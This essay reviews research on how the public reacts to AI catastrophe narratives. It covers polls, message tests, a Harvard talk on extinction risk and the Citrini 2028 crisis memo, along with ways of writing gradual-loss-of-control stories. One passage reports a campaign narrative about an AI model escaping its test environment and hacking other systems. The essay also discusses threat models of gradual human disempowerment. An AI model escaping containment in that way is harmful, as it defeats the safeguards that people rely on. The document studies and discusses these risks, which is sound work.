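Before and after reading, participants rated how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Their answers moved slightly towards greater concern, but not by enough to show that any text had an effect. Only 87 people, about 22 per text, continued past the reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest change.

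None of the four texts was a gradual failure story, but one expert participant raised the subject when asked to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. This expert said that people expect a rogue system and overlook "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". Another gave a related answer, that the pressing risk was unethical corporations. Others named misconceptions such as the belief that AI could simply be switched off or that current methods lead to general AI.

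The first round of ratings shows that people can believe in a risk without finding it urgent. Of the experts, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 42 per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence was "too far away to be worth worrying about". At least about 19 per cent must therefore have agreed with both.

### Arguments shown to the public

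Katja Grace and Nathan Young tried something similar on the American public. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, they call their poll "small and scrappy". It covered about 570 people over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again.

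In the main round, 20 per cent of people raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points from around 24 per cent. The arguments that raised estimates most were about what AI Impacts calls "normal human processes getting out of hand".

The arguments in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* fit the gradual failure story less well than the description does.

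| Argument | How things go wrong | Effect on estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI gives some people the power to create a future that others find catastrophic | Among the largest increases |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the development of other dangerous technologies and spreads access to them | Among the largest increases |
| Speed | Events move too fast for humans to make real choices | Among the largest increases |
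| Inferiority | AI becomes better at making decisions, so people hand most of them over and lose control | Below these |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition, which produces results that nobody wants | Among the worst |

The inferiority argument is the closest to a gradual failure story, and it did worse than the top three. The multi-agent argument, which did badly, resembles the second step of the seven-step example, in which firms copy their rivals to cut costs. Of the top three, the first is closer to Davidson's concentration of power, and the third depends on change being fast. People may well find human failings easier to believe in than hostile machines, but find a slow loss of control no easier to believe in.

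Even this conclusion depends on so few answers that a handful of people could have changed the order of the list. If the 500 people were evenly divided, about 45 read each argument, and perhaps nine of those raised their estimates and seven lowered them.

The poll also included a control argument, which was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants read it under the same introduction as the others, which presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. It was the third worst at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling. One participant rated a different argument 4 out of 5 and then reduced an estimate of 26 per cent to zero. Rating an argument as compelling evidently does not mean that it changed the reader's belief, so a writer who asks readers whether they found a story compelling may learn little about what they believe.

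Small changes in presentation affected people's estimates more than the content did. In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. People also gave much lower starting estimates when they chose from buttons, one of which was "less than 1 per cent", than when they used other methods.

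The argument that experts take the risk seriously did worst. A commenter suggested, plausibly, that this was because it quoted probabilities such as 5 per cent. Someone who had just estimated the risk at 24 per cent would learn that they were more worried than the experts.

### Extinction headlines and everyday headlines

Two political scientists, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), report a much larger set of experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI is already doing. In three studies between February and June 2024, they recruited 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.

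Three groups of participants each saw five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

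In the third study, 4,800 Americans judged whether AI was capable of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. They rated existential risks lower than immediate ones for capability and likelihood, but about the same for impact.

The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the increase in the third study was 0.31 points, which was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. They found no consistent sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but this difference just missed significance after correction.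 The third study found no such drop.

People therefore thought familiar harms were more likely than unfamiliar ones, as the first two premises of the claim predict. But they also had better evidence for the familiar harms, because fabricated videos and biased software already existed in 2024.

The third study shows a difference in belief between outcomes that people considered about equally serious. None of the three judgments measures worry, although Gilardi described the respondents as "much more worried about present risks" in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

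### Everyday harms and gradual catastrophe

The immediate harms in these experiments are a poor substitute for the gradual failure story, although both involve jobs, misinformation and ordinary institutions. Job loss is alarming, but it is an ordinary outcome. A gradual failure story starts with the same ordinary events and ends with humanity losing control, which no reader has ever seen.

A comparison between job loss and extinction therefore changes both how familiar the events are and how extreme the ending is. The table separates these two factors.

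| | Limited harm | Permanent loss of human control |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, gradual events | AI replaces many office workers, who need new jobs | Gradual failure story |
| Strange, sudden events | An AI system escapes from a laboratory, and engineers shut it down | Takeover story |

Most of the AI research compares the top left of the table with the bottom right. Suppose people rate their worry about job loss at 8 out of 10 and about a takeover at 5. If job loss worries them more because its events are familiar, a gradual failure story should also score about 8. If it worries them more because its ending is limited, the story should score about 5, like the takeover. If the fourth premise is right and familiar events make a catastrophe less alarming, the story should score below 5. The scores for job loss and takeover are compatible with all three results.

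A gradual story could also worry readers less than an extinction story simply because nobody dies in it. A fair test would give both stories the same ending, such as one in which people survive but cannot regain their influence.

No published experiment seems to have given one group a gradual failure story and another a takeover story, then compared the two groups' belief and worry.

Some people may, without being prompted, connect everyday harms to a loss of control. In focus groups reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, politically active, well-educated users of AI talked about threats to their jobs as part of a wider loss of control. Others described AI as something that happens to them. A message about redundancies might make such people think of the whole gradual failure story. But many people feel powerless against an employer, and that feeling needn't involve any belief about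 the future of civilisation.

### The nearest comparison so far

One survey asked the same people about both a gradual handover and superintelligence. In October 2025, the organisation Clearer Thinking showed 403 people in the United States 16 concerns about AI, one at a time and in random order (Travis M., *Study Report*). Participants rated each concern from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned").

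Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control came first, and the loss of jobs came fourth. Concentration of power, which Davidson considers the more likely outcome of the gradual story, came fifth. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs" came seventh, and "superintelligence" came thirteenth.

Gradual loss of control ranked six places above superintelligence among people's concerns, which is weak evidence against the idea that it fails to alarm people because it looks ordinary. In the shorter *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. notes that most concerns outside the top three clustered closely together, so a gap of six places may reflect very little difference in worry.

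The definitions were not equivalent either. People read that ceding control meant automated systems "coming to control more and more functions and aspects of society", leaving humans with less agency. This describes the middle of a gradual failure story but omits that the loss is permanent or catastrophic. The definition of superintelligence began with the words "The hypothetical scenario", which could easily lead readers to consider it unlikely.

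A rating of concern can also reflect both how likely a development seems and how alarming it would be. Someone might be more concerned about ceding control because it seems much more probable, even though a superintelligent machine would frighten them far more if they believed in it. To separate the two, the researchers would have had to ask how likely people thought each development was.

Half of the participants also read a longer description of each concern. The one for ceding control described software that chooses which advertisements to run and which videos people watch next, while the one for superintelligence built up to "the end of all life on earth". Participants who read the longer versions were on average 0.14 points more concerned than the others, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But the average covers all 16 concerns, so the longer descriptions could have calmed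 people about some concerns and alarmed them about others, with the effects cancelling out. Many participants may also have made up their minds already, since 74 per cent said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI.

People who worried about one AI harm tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between pairs of concerns was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in people's answers. This doesn't support the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry and that worrying about jobs therefore leaves less for a loss of control. It doesn't rule the idea out either, because anxious people could worry more about everything while each still had a limit. But Hoes and Gilardi also found no consistent distraction, and the two findings together make a strong trade-off between AI worries less likely.

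### Messages meant to produce action

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Respondents answered 15 questions. For each, they saw four messages and picked the one that would make them most likely to act and the one that would make them least likely. They saw each message about three times on average.

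Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth. The messages about children were the most consistent, which suggests that the exact wording mattered less for that theme.

This method forces people to choose, so respondents can't call everything important. But the scores are only relative, so one message has to come last even if all 18 would get people to protest, or if none would. Respondents also judged what would make them act, and nobody checked whether they did.

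Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could lower a theme's score a lot. The mental health theme did poorly mainly because of a single message about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's score would have been about average. A better-written message about existential risk might also have done better, though probably not well enough to overtake the jobs theme.

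None of the six themes was a gradual loss of human control, so the test has the same gap as the earlier experiments. The inequality and jobs themes cover some causes of such a loss, and the existential risk theme covers its severity.

People in the focus groups cared deeply about work but seldom connected a threat to their own job with politics, which complicates the success of the jobs theme. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. This is a serious problem for the gradual failure story, because its early steps are the kind that people deal with privately.

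#### A British trial with a different winner

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* summarises a March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab in which messages about job loss did less well. The researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the index, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores appear to be relative to the most effective message, so 14 would not mean that 14 per cent of people were willing to act.

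Extinction motivated people least in both studies, but the results for jobs differed. The American test did not include environmental messages, so jobs were not compared with them. The British participants had also spent time reading about one harm, whereas the Americans compared single sentences. Unemployment may also mean something different in the two countries.

Unlike most of this research, the British trial measured a real action, and more than a quarter of participants had signed a petition for AI regulation by the end. According to the post, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. If so, the fifth premise, that readers act only if they believe and feel alarm, may be wrong about the emotion. People get angry at someone, but everyone in the gradual failure story has a respectable reason for what they do. A version that named the company whose data centre had raised the town's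 electricity bills might lead more readers to act, even if it were no more frightening.

The post supports its argument by comparing two public campaigns. About 300 people joined a London protest in February 2026, which the organisers, PauseAI, called a major step forward for their campaign on extinction risk. A petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, so the numbers overstate the difference. But the Pennsylvania campaign did stop the project.

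#### From everyday harms to catastrophe in one message

Campaigners can combine current and future harms in one message. The polling firm Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, and used dials to record their reactions to messages about AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one narrative in favour of safety rules worked with all four groups. It started with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped from its test environment and hacked others, and finished with future catastrophes.

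Of the tested messages, this one comes closest to a gradual failure story, and its ordinary opening evidently did not stop people from responding to the rest. But the middle of the narrative is about a deceptive machine, which belongs in a takeover story, and humans cause the catastrophe at the end. Focus groups are also small, and these had no comparison group that heard the same parts in a different order. We can't tell whether the everyday opening helped or whether people responded mainly to the escaped model.

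### Fearful and hopeful articles

If alarming stories were less believable, a frightening article should raise readers' estimates of the risk less than a milder one would, or even lower them. Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, collected some of the best evidence on this in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. She randomly assigned them to a control group or to read one of three articles, each explaining that AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article covered only the risks, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third began frighteningly and ended hopefully.

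The fearful article raised participants' assessment of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Among readers of the fearful article, 9 per cent rated the risk "extremely high", compared with 2 per cent of the control group, and the share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. The same pattern appeared in participants' estimates of how likely an existential catastrophe was within five and ten years, so the fearful article changed belief as well as worry.

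Readers also found the fearful article less credible than the others. The trade-off the claim describes was therefore real, but fear raised people's estimates by more than the loss of credibility lowered them.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article had the highest average, but the differences between the three were not significant. Johanna attributes the hopeful article's success partly to its credibility and partly to readers' greater confidence that regulation would work, which fits the research on efficacy. The fearful article was the most effective at increasing support for a six-month pause in AI development. The fearful and hopeful articles both slightly increased people's intention to read or talk about AI risk in the following six months, and both fear and hope seemed to contribute.

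Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Each tone also had only one article, so some other feature of the texts may have caused the differences. All three articles described the same two dangers in more or less frightening ways, so the experiment tests the effect of alarm but cannot show what happens when a writer makes the catastrophe itself more ordinary.

### An hour with an extinction argument

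Warnings of extinction did poorly in the message tests but well at a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

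| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Confidence in that estimate, from 1 to 5 | 2.72 | 3.02 |
| Agree that the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The median probability rose further, from 50 to 70 per cent, but this is partly due to the answer options. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Sixty-one per cent did not change their answer.

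As this audience heard more of an alarming story, their belief in it and the priority they gave it both rose. The effect was largest among the 15 people who had heard little about the subject before. Nine of them raised their estimates, none lowered them, and the average increase was 12 percentage points. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

This audience was very unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their average estimate was already about 50 per cent before the talk. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered a similar question. Their median answer was 5 per cent and their average 16.2 per cent, though they were not told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The Harvard event also had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to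 agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. About half of the roughly 180 people who attended are missing from the results.

The probability question counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so someone who came away convinced that humans would slowly lose their influence would have given the same answer as someone who expected machines to kill everyone. Given the book's title, most people presumably had extinction in mind.

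The difference from the message tests may be due as much to format as to audience. A sentence about extinction is tested against a sentence about jobs before readers have heard any reason to believe the extinction claim, while Soares had an hour to give reasons and answer objections. A story of gradual failure probably needs that explanation even more. Readers can understand "AI could take your job" on its own, but they need the six preceding steps to make sense of "your vote could stop mattering."

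## An ordinary-seeming story that caused alarm, and how such stories are built

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* seems to have alarmed its readers, even though a story built from ordinary steps involving office software, card fees and mortgages might be expected to be believable but less alarming. Citrini (2026), a small investment-research firm, published it on a Sunday in February 2026. American share prices fell sharply the next day, and several commentators thought the story might be part of the reason.

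### The Citrini memo

James van Geelen, who founded Citrini, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah presented the story as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In the memo, American unemployment is 10.2 per cent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, has fallen 38 per cent from its October 2026 peak, even though AI has worked as well as its makers hoped.

1. In late 2025, AI coding agents become good enough for a company to build its own version of software that it rents. A buyer at one large company uses this threat to get a 30 per cent discount.
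2. Software firms lose revenue, cut staff and spend the savings on AI. Their customers cut staff too. Because the software firms charge per user, a customer that dismisses 15 per cent of its staff also cancels 15 per cent of its licences.
3. AI agents start to shop for consumers and compare every price. Delivery apps, travel sites, insurers and card companies lose the money they made from people's habits and impatience.
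4. Dismissed professionals take worse jobs, and those still in work save more in case they are next. The top tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending, so sales fall across the economy.
5. Firms with falling sales buy more AI to cut costs, which leads to more dismissals.
6. Software companies default on their loans in 2027. Life insurers hold many of these loans, so the losses threaten household savings, and markets crash in November.
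7. House prices fall in San Francisco, Seattle and Austin, and investors begin to doubt the country's $13 trillion of mortgages.
8. Tax receipts shrink just as more people need support, while politicians argue about what to do.

Citrini writes, "Each company's individual response was rational. The collective result was catastrophic." This could also summarize gradual disempowerment. Most of the steps resemble things office workers have seen, such as a round of redundancies or a haggle over a software contract. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Ghost GDP,' a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, called the scenario "scarily plausible". The claim about gradual failure would lead us to expect few scenarios to be both scary and plausible.

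However, the story is not very gradual. It takes about two years and includes a crash in a particular month, so we can use it to test whether ordinary events prevent alarm, but not whether slow ones do.

### Did the memo move the market?

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman reports that the Dow, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 800 points that Monday. He thinks the memo "may have played a role", but adds that it is always hard to know why markets move on a given day. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) similarly suggests that self-published fiction may have partly caused the week's dip. FXStreet (2026) reports that people suddenly cited the memo as the catalyst for selling that began in mid-afternoon, London time, but it also asks whether AI was really the reason.

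The main evidence for the memo's influence is timing, which fits other causes too. The Supreme Court had just struck down most of President Trump's tariffs, and he had responded with new ones. The European Union had suspended work on its trade deal with the United States, and there were reports that Trump might attack Iran. On the Tuesday, Brady (2026) reported that European markets were falling as the new tariffs took effect. Investors were also already worried about AI. On 11 February, Citrini had described them selling software shares because of "the threat of a threat". The memo may have given worried investors a reason to continue selling.

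Comparing companies would give better evidence. The memo names DoorDash, Mastercard and American Express among the losers. If their shares fell much further than those of similar companies it does not name, and further than those of importers exposed to the tariffs, the memo would be a more likely cause.

Even if the memo caused the whole fall in share prices, that would not show that readers believed it. Suppose an investor thinks that shares would lose 38 per cent in this scenario, and after reading about it raises its probability from 1 to 4 per cent. The expected loss rises by 0.03 × 38, or about 1.1 per cent. The investor should then sell unless the price drops by about that much, even though they still think the story is 96 per cent likely to be wrong. Another investor might think the story is nonsense but sell because they expect others to. In an investors' forum thread started by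 james22, one member called the memo "a great work of fiction" and then said that the changes ahead made it hard to know where to put money. The claim's fifth premise, that readers act only if they believe the story and feel alarm, is therefore wrong about investors, who can act on a small probability because selling shares costs little.

### Was the scenario sound?

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Frank Flight, who wrote the rebuttal, pointed out that job postings for software engineers had risen 11 per cent in a year and that daily use of generative AI at work was stable. These figures show that the crisis had not begun in early 2026, but they do not refute the memo, in which software job postings fall sharply only at the end of that year.

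Flight's argument about computing costs is stronger. Replacing white-collar workers would take far more computing power than firms use now, and the extra demand would raise its price. Once a task costs more to automate than to give to a person, firms will keep the person. Rising computing costs would therefore slow the cycle of dismissals and AI spending that Citrini describes as having "no natural brake".

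Flight and Krugman both deny that AI would reduce total demand. If AI makes firms more productive, prices fall and people who keep their incomes can buy more. Krugman notes that streaming wiped out video rental shops within a few years without causing a recession. Flight adds that the scenario requires labour income to collapse and the owners of capital to spend none of their income.

A less extreme change could still reduce consumer spending, as an equation from Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, shows:

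C = c × s × Y + (1 − c) × (1 − s) × Y

Here C is consumer spending, Y is total output, s is the share of output that goes to workers, and c is the fraction of their income that workers spend. Owners of capital spend a smaller fraction, 1 − c. Suppose c is 0.8 and s falls from 56 to 46 per cent, as it does in the memo. Consumer spending then falls from 53.6 to 47.6 per cent of output, and output would have to grow by about 13 per cent to keep consumer spending where it was. But total demand also includes investment and government spending, so it need not fall if owners invest enough of their remaining income in factories and data centres.

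Krugman's one exception is that AI could cause a recession if the people and firms it hurt were so deeply in debt that they had to cut spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He sees no evidence of this, but the memo's account of loans and mortgages describes a version of it. In Chen's example, a borrower whose income is 1.5 times their debt payments has about a 2 per cent chance of defaulting in a year. Permanently losing 20 per cent of their income raises that chance to 18 per cent, and losing 30 per cent raises it to 40 per cent. A national crisis would also require many borrowers to lose income at the same time and lenders to be unable or unwilling to change their loan terms.

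Chen's paper is a formal model of much the same chain of events as the memo, and he calls it a stress test rather than a forecast. It has three possible outcomes. New kinds of work may replace the old, workers' share of income may settle at a lower level, or that share may fall towards zero unless governments intervene. The short proof that separates the last two has a flaw. Chen measures stability by

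λ = −[d × f′ − ρ′ + β × c]

where a negative λ means that the economy settles down. The term d × f′ is how strongly faster AI progress displaces workers, ρ′ concerns the creation of new work, and β is how strongly falling sales push firms to automate. A larger d × f′ makes λ more negative, so by this formula faster displacement makes the economy more stable, whereas Chen concludes the opposite. The wage data don't settle the matter either. Between 2019 and 2023, pay grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI, but this was already true between 2015 and 2019, and the additional slowdown was not statistically significant.

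### What bettors thought

A betting market gave the scenario a price. According to Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* (2026), an automated analysis of the market, the bet pays out if official figures published before July 2028 show at least three of these five conditions:

- unemployment above 10 per cent
- a fall of more than 30 per cent in the S&P 500
- a fall of more than 10 per cent in a year in house values in major cities
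- a share of national income going to labour below 50 per cent
- consumer prices lower than a year earlier

In mid-June 2026 the bet's price implied a probability of 29 per cent, while Octagon AI's own model estimated 19 per cent. A war or pandemic that caused a deep enough recession would also count, so Citrini's story, in which AI is the cause, should be less likely than the bet's outcome.

If, as the price implies, there is a 29 per cent chance that at least three of the five conditions are met, the average number met must be at least 3 × 0.29 = 0.87. That is an average probability of at least 17 per cent per condition. If the conditions were unrelated, each would need a probability of about 38 per cent, but one recession could bring about several of them, so the true figures could be much closer to 17. A bettor who gives each condition only 5 per cent cannot consistently put the chance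 of three or more above about 8 per cent.

Seventeen per cent seems high for some of these. American unemployment has exceeded 10 per cent in only two periods since the Second World War, in 1982–83 and 2020. The labour-share condition may be much more likely, in which case the others could be less likely. Octagon AI also reports that only $876 had been traded in the previous 24 hours, so a few people may have kept the price where it was.

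### What made it alarming

The crisis was only 28 months away, so readers could expect to still have the same job and mortgage when it came. The exact figures let them estimate what it would do to their savings. Many of them were probably well-paid professionals with investments and good credit, the people who lose most in the story. They also had very high efficacy, as research on fear appeals calls it, because they could sell their shares in seconds without anyone else's agreement.

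A slower story circulating at the same time shows how much readers' own money may matter. Lichtenberg reports that the analyst Paul Kedrosky compared the effects of AI to the "Engels' pause", a period around 1800 when output per person in Britain grew but wages stagnated. A repeat would harm workers for decades, and this story is closer to the gradual failure story because it needs no crash. But profits would rise, so an investor who believed it would have a reason to hold shares.

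Readers may also have trusted the source. Citrini was already the leading finance newsletter on Substack. The story took the form of a market report, with invented headlines from Bloomberg and the *Financial Times*. Krugman compares it to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which imitated news bulletins. By his account, the play frightened thousands of Americans who were already anxious about the economy and the threat of war.

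The story had all these features at once, so we can't tell how much each one mattered. It also stands out because it caused alarm, while many other AI scenarios have moved no market. It shows that ordinary steps don't always prevent alarm, but it is weak evidence of how often a similar story would work.

Citrini ended by telling investors that they still had time to check their portfolios, and society that it still had time to be "proactive". Readers knew how to follow the first piece of advice, but selling shares protects the seller without making a crisis less likely. A writer who wants laws or treaties has to get people to act together, and the market's reaction gives little reason to think that this would be as easy as getting them to sell.

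### An economic crisis is not a loss of control

People in the memo are poorer and angrier, but they are still in charge. Protesters blockade the offices of AI companies, the central bank holds an emergency meeting, and the parties fight over redistribution before a presidential election whose result matters. Citrini calls finding a new balance for the economy one of the few tasks that only humans can do. High unemployment has also fallen after past recessions, whereas in the gradual failure story people end up unable to recover their influence. Chen also treats an economic crisis and a loss of control as independent of each other.

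The memo covers roughly the first three steps of the seven-step example, in which firms adopt AI agents, rivals follow and wages shrink as a share of income. Its consumer agents also resemble part of the fifth step, in which people rely on AI for advice. A crisis at this point could interrupt the rest of the sequence if voters demanded limits on AI, but it could also speed the sequence up. One bill in the memo would pay households from a public share of the returns from AI. That might end the recession, but it would also create the dependence on the state that the later steps start from.

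### Devices for a gradual story

A writer who wants the seven-step story to cause alarm can borrow some of Citrini's methods and add others. Adding an event cannot make the story more probable, by the conjunction rule. How much it lowers the probability depends on whether the story requires the event or only uses it as an example.

#### Dates

"Officials let AI draft the budget" feels more immediate when written as "In March 2029, the finance ministry publishes its first budget drafted by AI". A near date should add alarm, since climate messages that made the danger feel closer had some effect. But taken literally, a date can also make the story much less likely. Suppose a reader gives an event a 90 per cent chance of happening eventually but only a 10 per cent chance of happening in 2029. Adding the date makes that step of the story nine times less likely. Four such steps, each with a 10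 per cent chance of falling in the right year given the steps before it, have a combined probability of 1 in 10,000.

Most readers will treat the dates as approximate, but the story may lose credibility later because readers can check dated events against the news. One such event is Citrini's invented headline for October 2026, in which the software company ServiceNow cuts 15 per cent of its workforce. If the events in a story about slow change are five years late, readers may decide that they are not happening at all. Intervals are safer than dates and can still give the reader a sense of how little time there is, as in "Within five years of the first AI-drafted budget, nobody at the ministry can draft one without AI."

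#### Thresholds

In the memo, labour's share of output falls from 56 to 46 per cent. It must pass 50 on the way, so a writer can mention that moment without adding a new event. A gradual failure story could mark the first budget that no human official can explain, or the first election after which no major policy changes. Mentioning a threshold doesn't make the story less probable if the story already contains the trend that crosses it, but adding that the crossing sets off a panic or a change in the law does.

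The evidence for this device is better than for any other because of the lake-graph experiments, although these measured perceived impact, not alarm. The threshold must also be something people can observe. Chen points out that hiring freezes are hard to detect because the sign is a job that nobody created. The loss of political influence is also hard to detect, since no statistical office counts the policies that voters could once have changed.

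#### One person over many years

Citrini's best-known character is probably an unnamed product manager who earned $180,000 a year, lost her job and now makes $45,000 driving for Uber. She appears for only a few sentences, but a gradual story could follow someone for longer. For example, it could show Marta, a budget official, checking every line of a budget drafted by an AI system in 2028. By 2034 she checks only a sample. In 2041 a new minister asks her for a budget that favours schools over data centres, and she finds that nobody in the building knows how to write one.

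Marta makes the later steps easier to picture, and readers who become absorbed in a story tend to find it more credible. She hardly affects the forecast's probability, because she is only an example and the forecast could come true with a different official. She would mislead readers only if her experience were unusual and the story presented it as typical.

Marta's story could still alarm people about the wrong thing. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people often treated a threat to their job as a private problem. If Marta is dismissed in 2034, readers may think about retraining. The story would be better if she kept her job, salary and office and lost only the ability to change the budget. That version would be more accurate but probably less moving, and there is little evidence about how readers would respond to a character who is comfortable and powerless.

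#### A crisis at the end

Kasirzadeh's scenario builds up slowly until a triggering event causes a collapse. In Part II of Christiano's account, a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster could set off failures in many automated systems at once, faster than people can contain them. Such an ending adds the sudden change and the deaths that a gradual story usually lacks. It also provides a cause that looks big enough to readers who expect a large outcome to have a large cause.

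Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that societies become as dependent on AI as they are in the sixth step, and a 40 per cent chance that a crisis then ends human control. The story with the crisis has a probability of 12 per cent. If the reader also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that humans lose control at that stage without a crisis, the broader claim that humans lose control by this route has a probability of 0.3 × (0.4 + 0.2), or 18 per cent. By presenting the crisis as one possible ending, the writer can make the broader claim, which is six percentage points more likely.

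A crisis can also help people recover, because it ends the argument about whether anything is wrong. Citrini's crash, for example, leads to protests and draft laws. The AI safety researchers surveyed in 2020 considered Part II about as likely as the slower Part I, but the survey did not measure which they found more alarming.

#### Visible human incompetence

In the memo, the government seems confused, the right calls redistribution Marxism, and the left suspects a gift to big companies. Readers have seen politicians behave like this, so they can easily believe in a failure to respond. Some readers expect an institution to step in, and the memo addresses this by showing one that tries but responds badly. The blunders also give readers someone to be angry with, and that anger may matter more than fear if the link between anger and action found in the British trial holds.

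The more mistakes a story requires, the less likely it is. Suppose a government has five independent chances to change course and a 40 per cent chance of mishandling each. The chance that it mishandles at least one is 1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 92 per cent, but the chance that it mishandles all five is 0.4<sup>5</sup>, or about 1 per cent. A takeover story may require only one mistake, such as a laboratory skipping a safety test. In a gradual story, people have many chances to recover, so incompetence alone is a weak explanation for missing them all. The mistakes would have to be connected, for example because every ministry relies on the same AI advice, but then dependence on AI explains most of the failure.

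Blaming incompetence also gives the story a more encouraging lesson, that voters can prevent the next disaster by electing more capable people. But Kulveit and colleagues describe competitive pressures that capable people would face too. A writer could stay closer to their argument by making the officials intelligent and well informed, and having them give in to these pressures for reasons readers would accept, though readers would then have nobody to blame.

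### Adding detail honestly

Writers can add a detail to help readers understand how something could happen or to make an unlikely story feel likely, and the same detail can do both. Citrini explains how investment firms bought life insurers and put policyholders' money into loans to software companies. This shows readers a real way for losses to spread, and Chen notes that international financial regulators had raised concerns about such links independently of AI. But an invented report that 487,000 people filed for unemployment benefits in a week explains no more than "a sharp rise" would.

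But exact figures also make a scenario testable. Without numbers such as 10.2 and 38 per cent, nobody could have written clear terms for a bet on whether the crisis would happen. Giving a precise figure is more honest if the writer will accept it as a test than if they include it to look like research and will drop it as soon as it proves wrong.

Citrini told readers at the start that the memo was "a scenario, not a prediction", and at the end that some of it would not happen. But the memo mixed real and invented events about the same companies. Investors bought the software company Zendesk in 2022 with $5 billion of loans, but the memo invented its default in September 2027 and presented it as a *Financial Times* headline. It also attributed an invented remark to Kevin Warsh as head of the American central bank. A reader who saw only a screenshot could easily take these for news. Welles's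 broadcast included reminders that it was a play, but some listeners missed them or were not convinced.

Labels next to the invented details and a separate account of which steps rest on evidence would each help more than a warning at the top. Thresholds need particular care because they can mislead even when every fact is true. The lake graph, for example, led many people to see a sudden change in a steady trend. A writer who marks the first budget that no official can explain should also show the years of decline before it.

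Citrini gave no probability for its scenario. If it had, readers could have compared the figure with how likely the story felt after all the headlines and share prices. A low figure would reassure some readers, so a writer who wants to cause alarm may be reluctant to include one. But a low figure can still justify action, as it did for the investor who put the chance of the crisis at 4 per cent.
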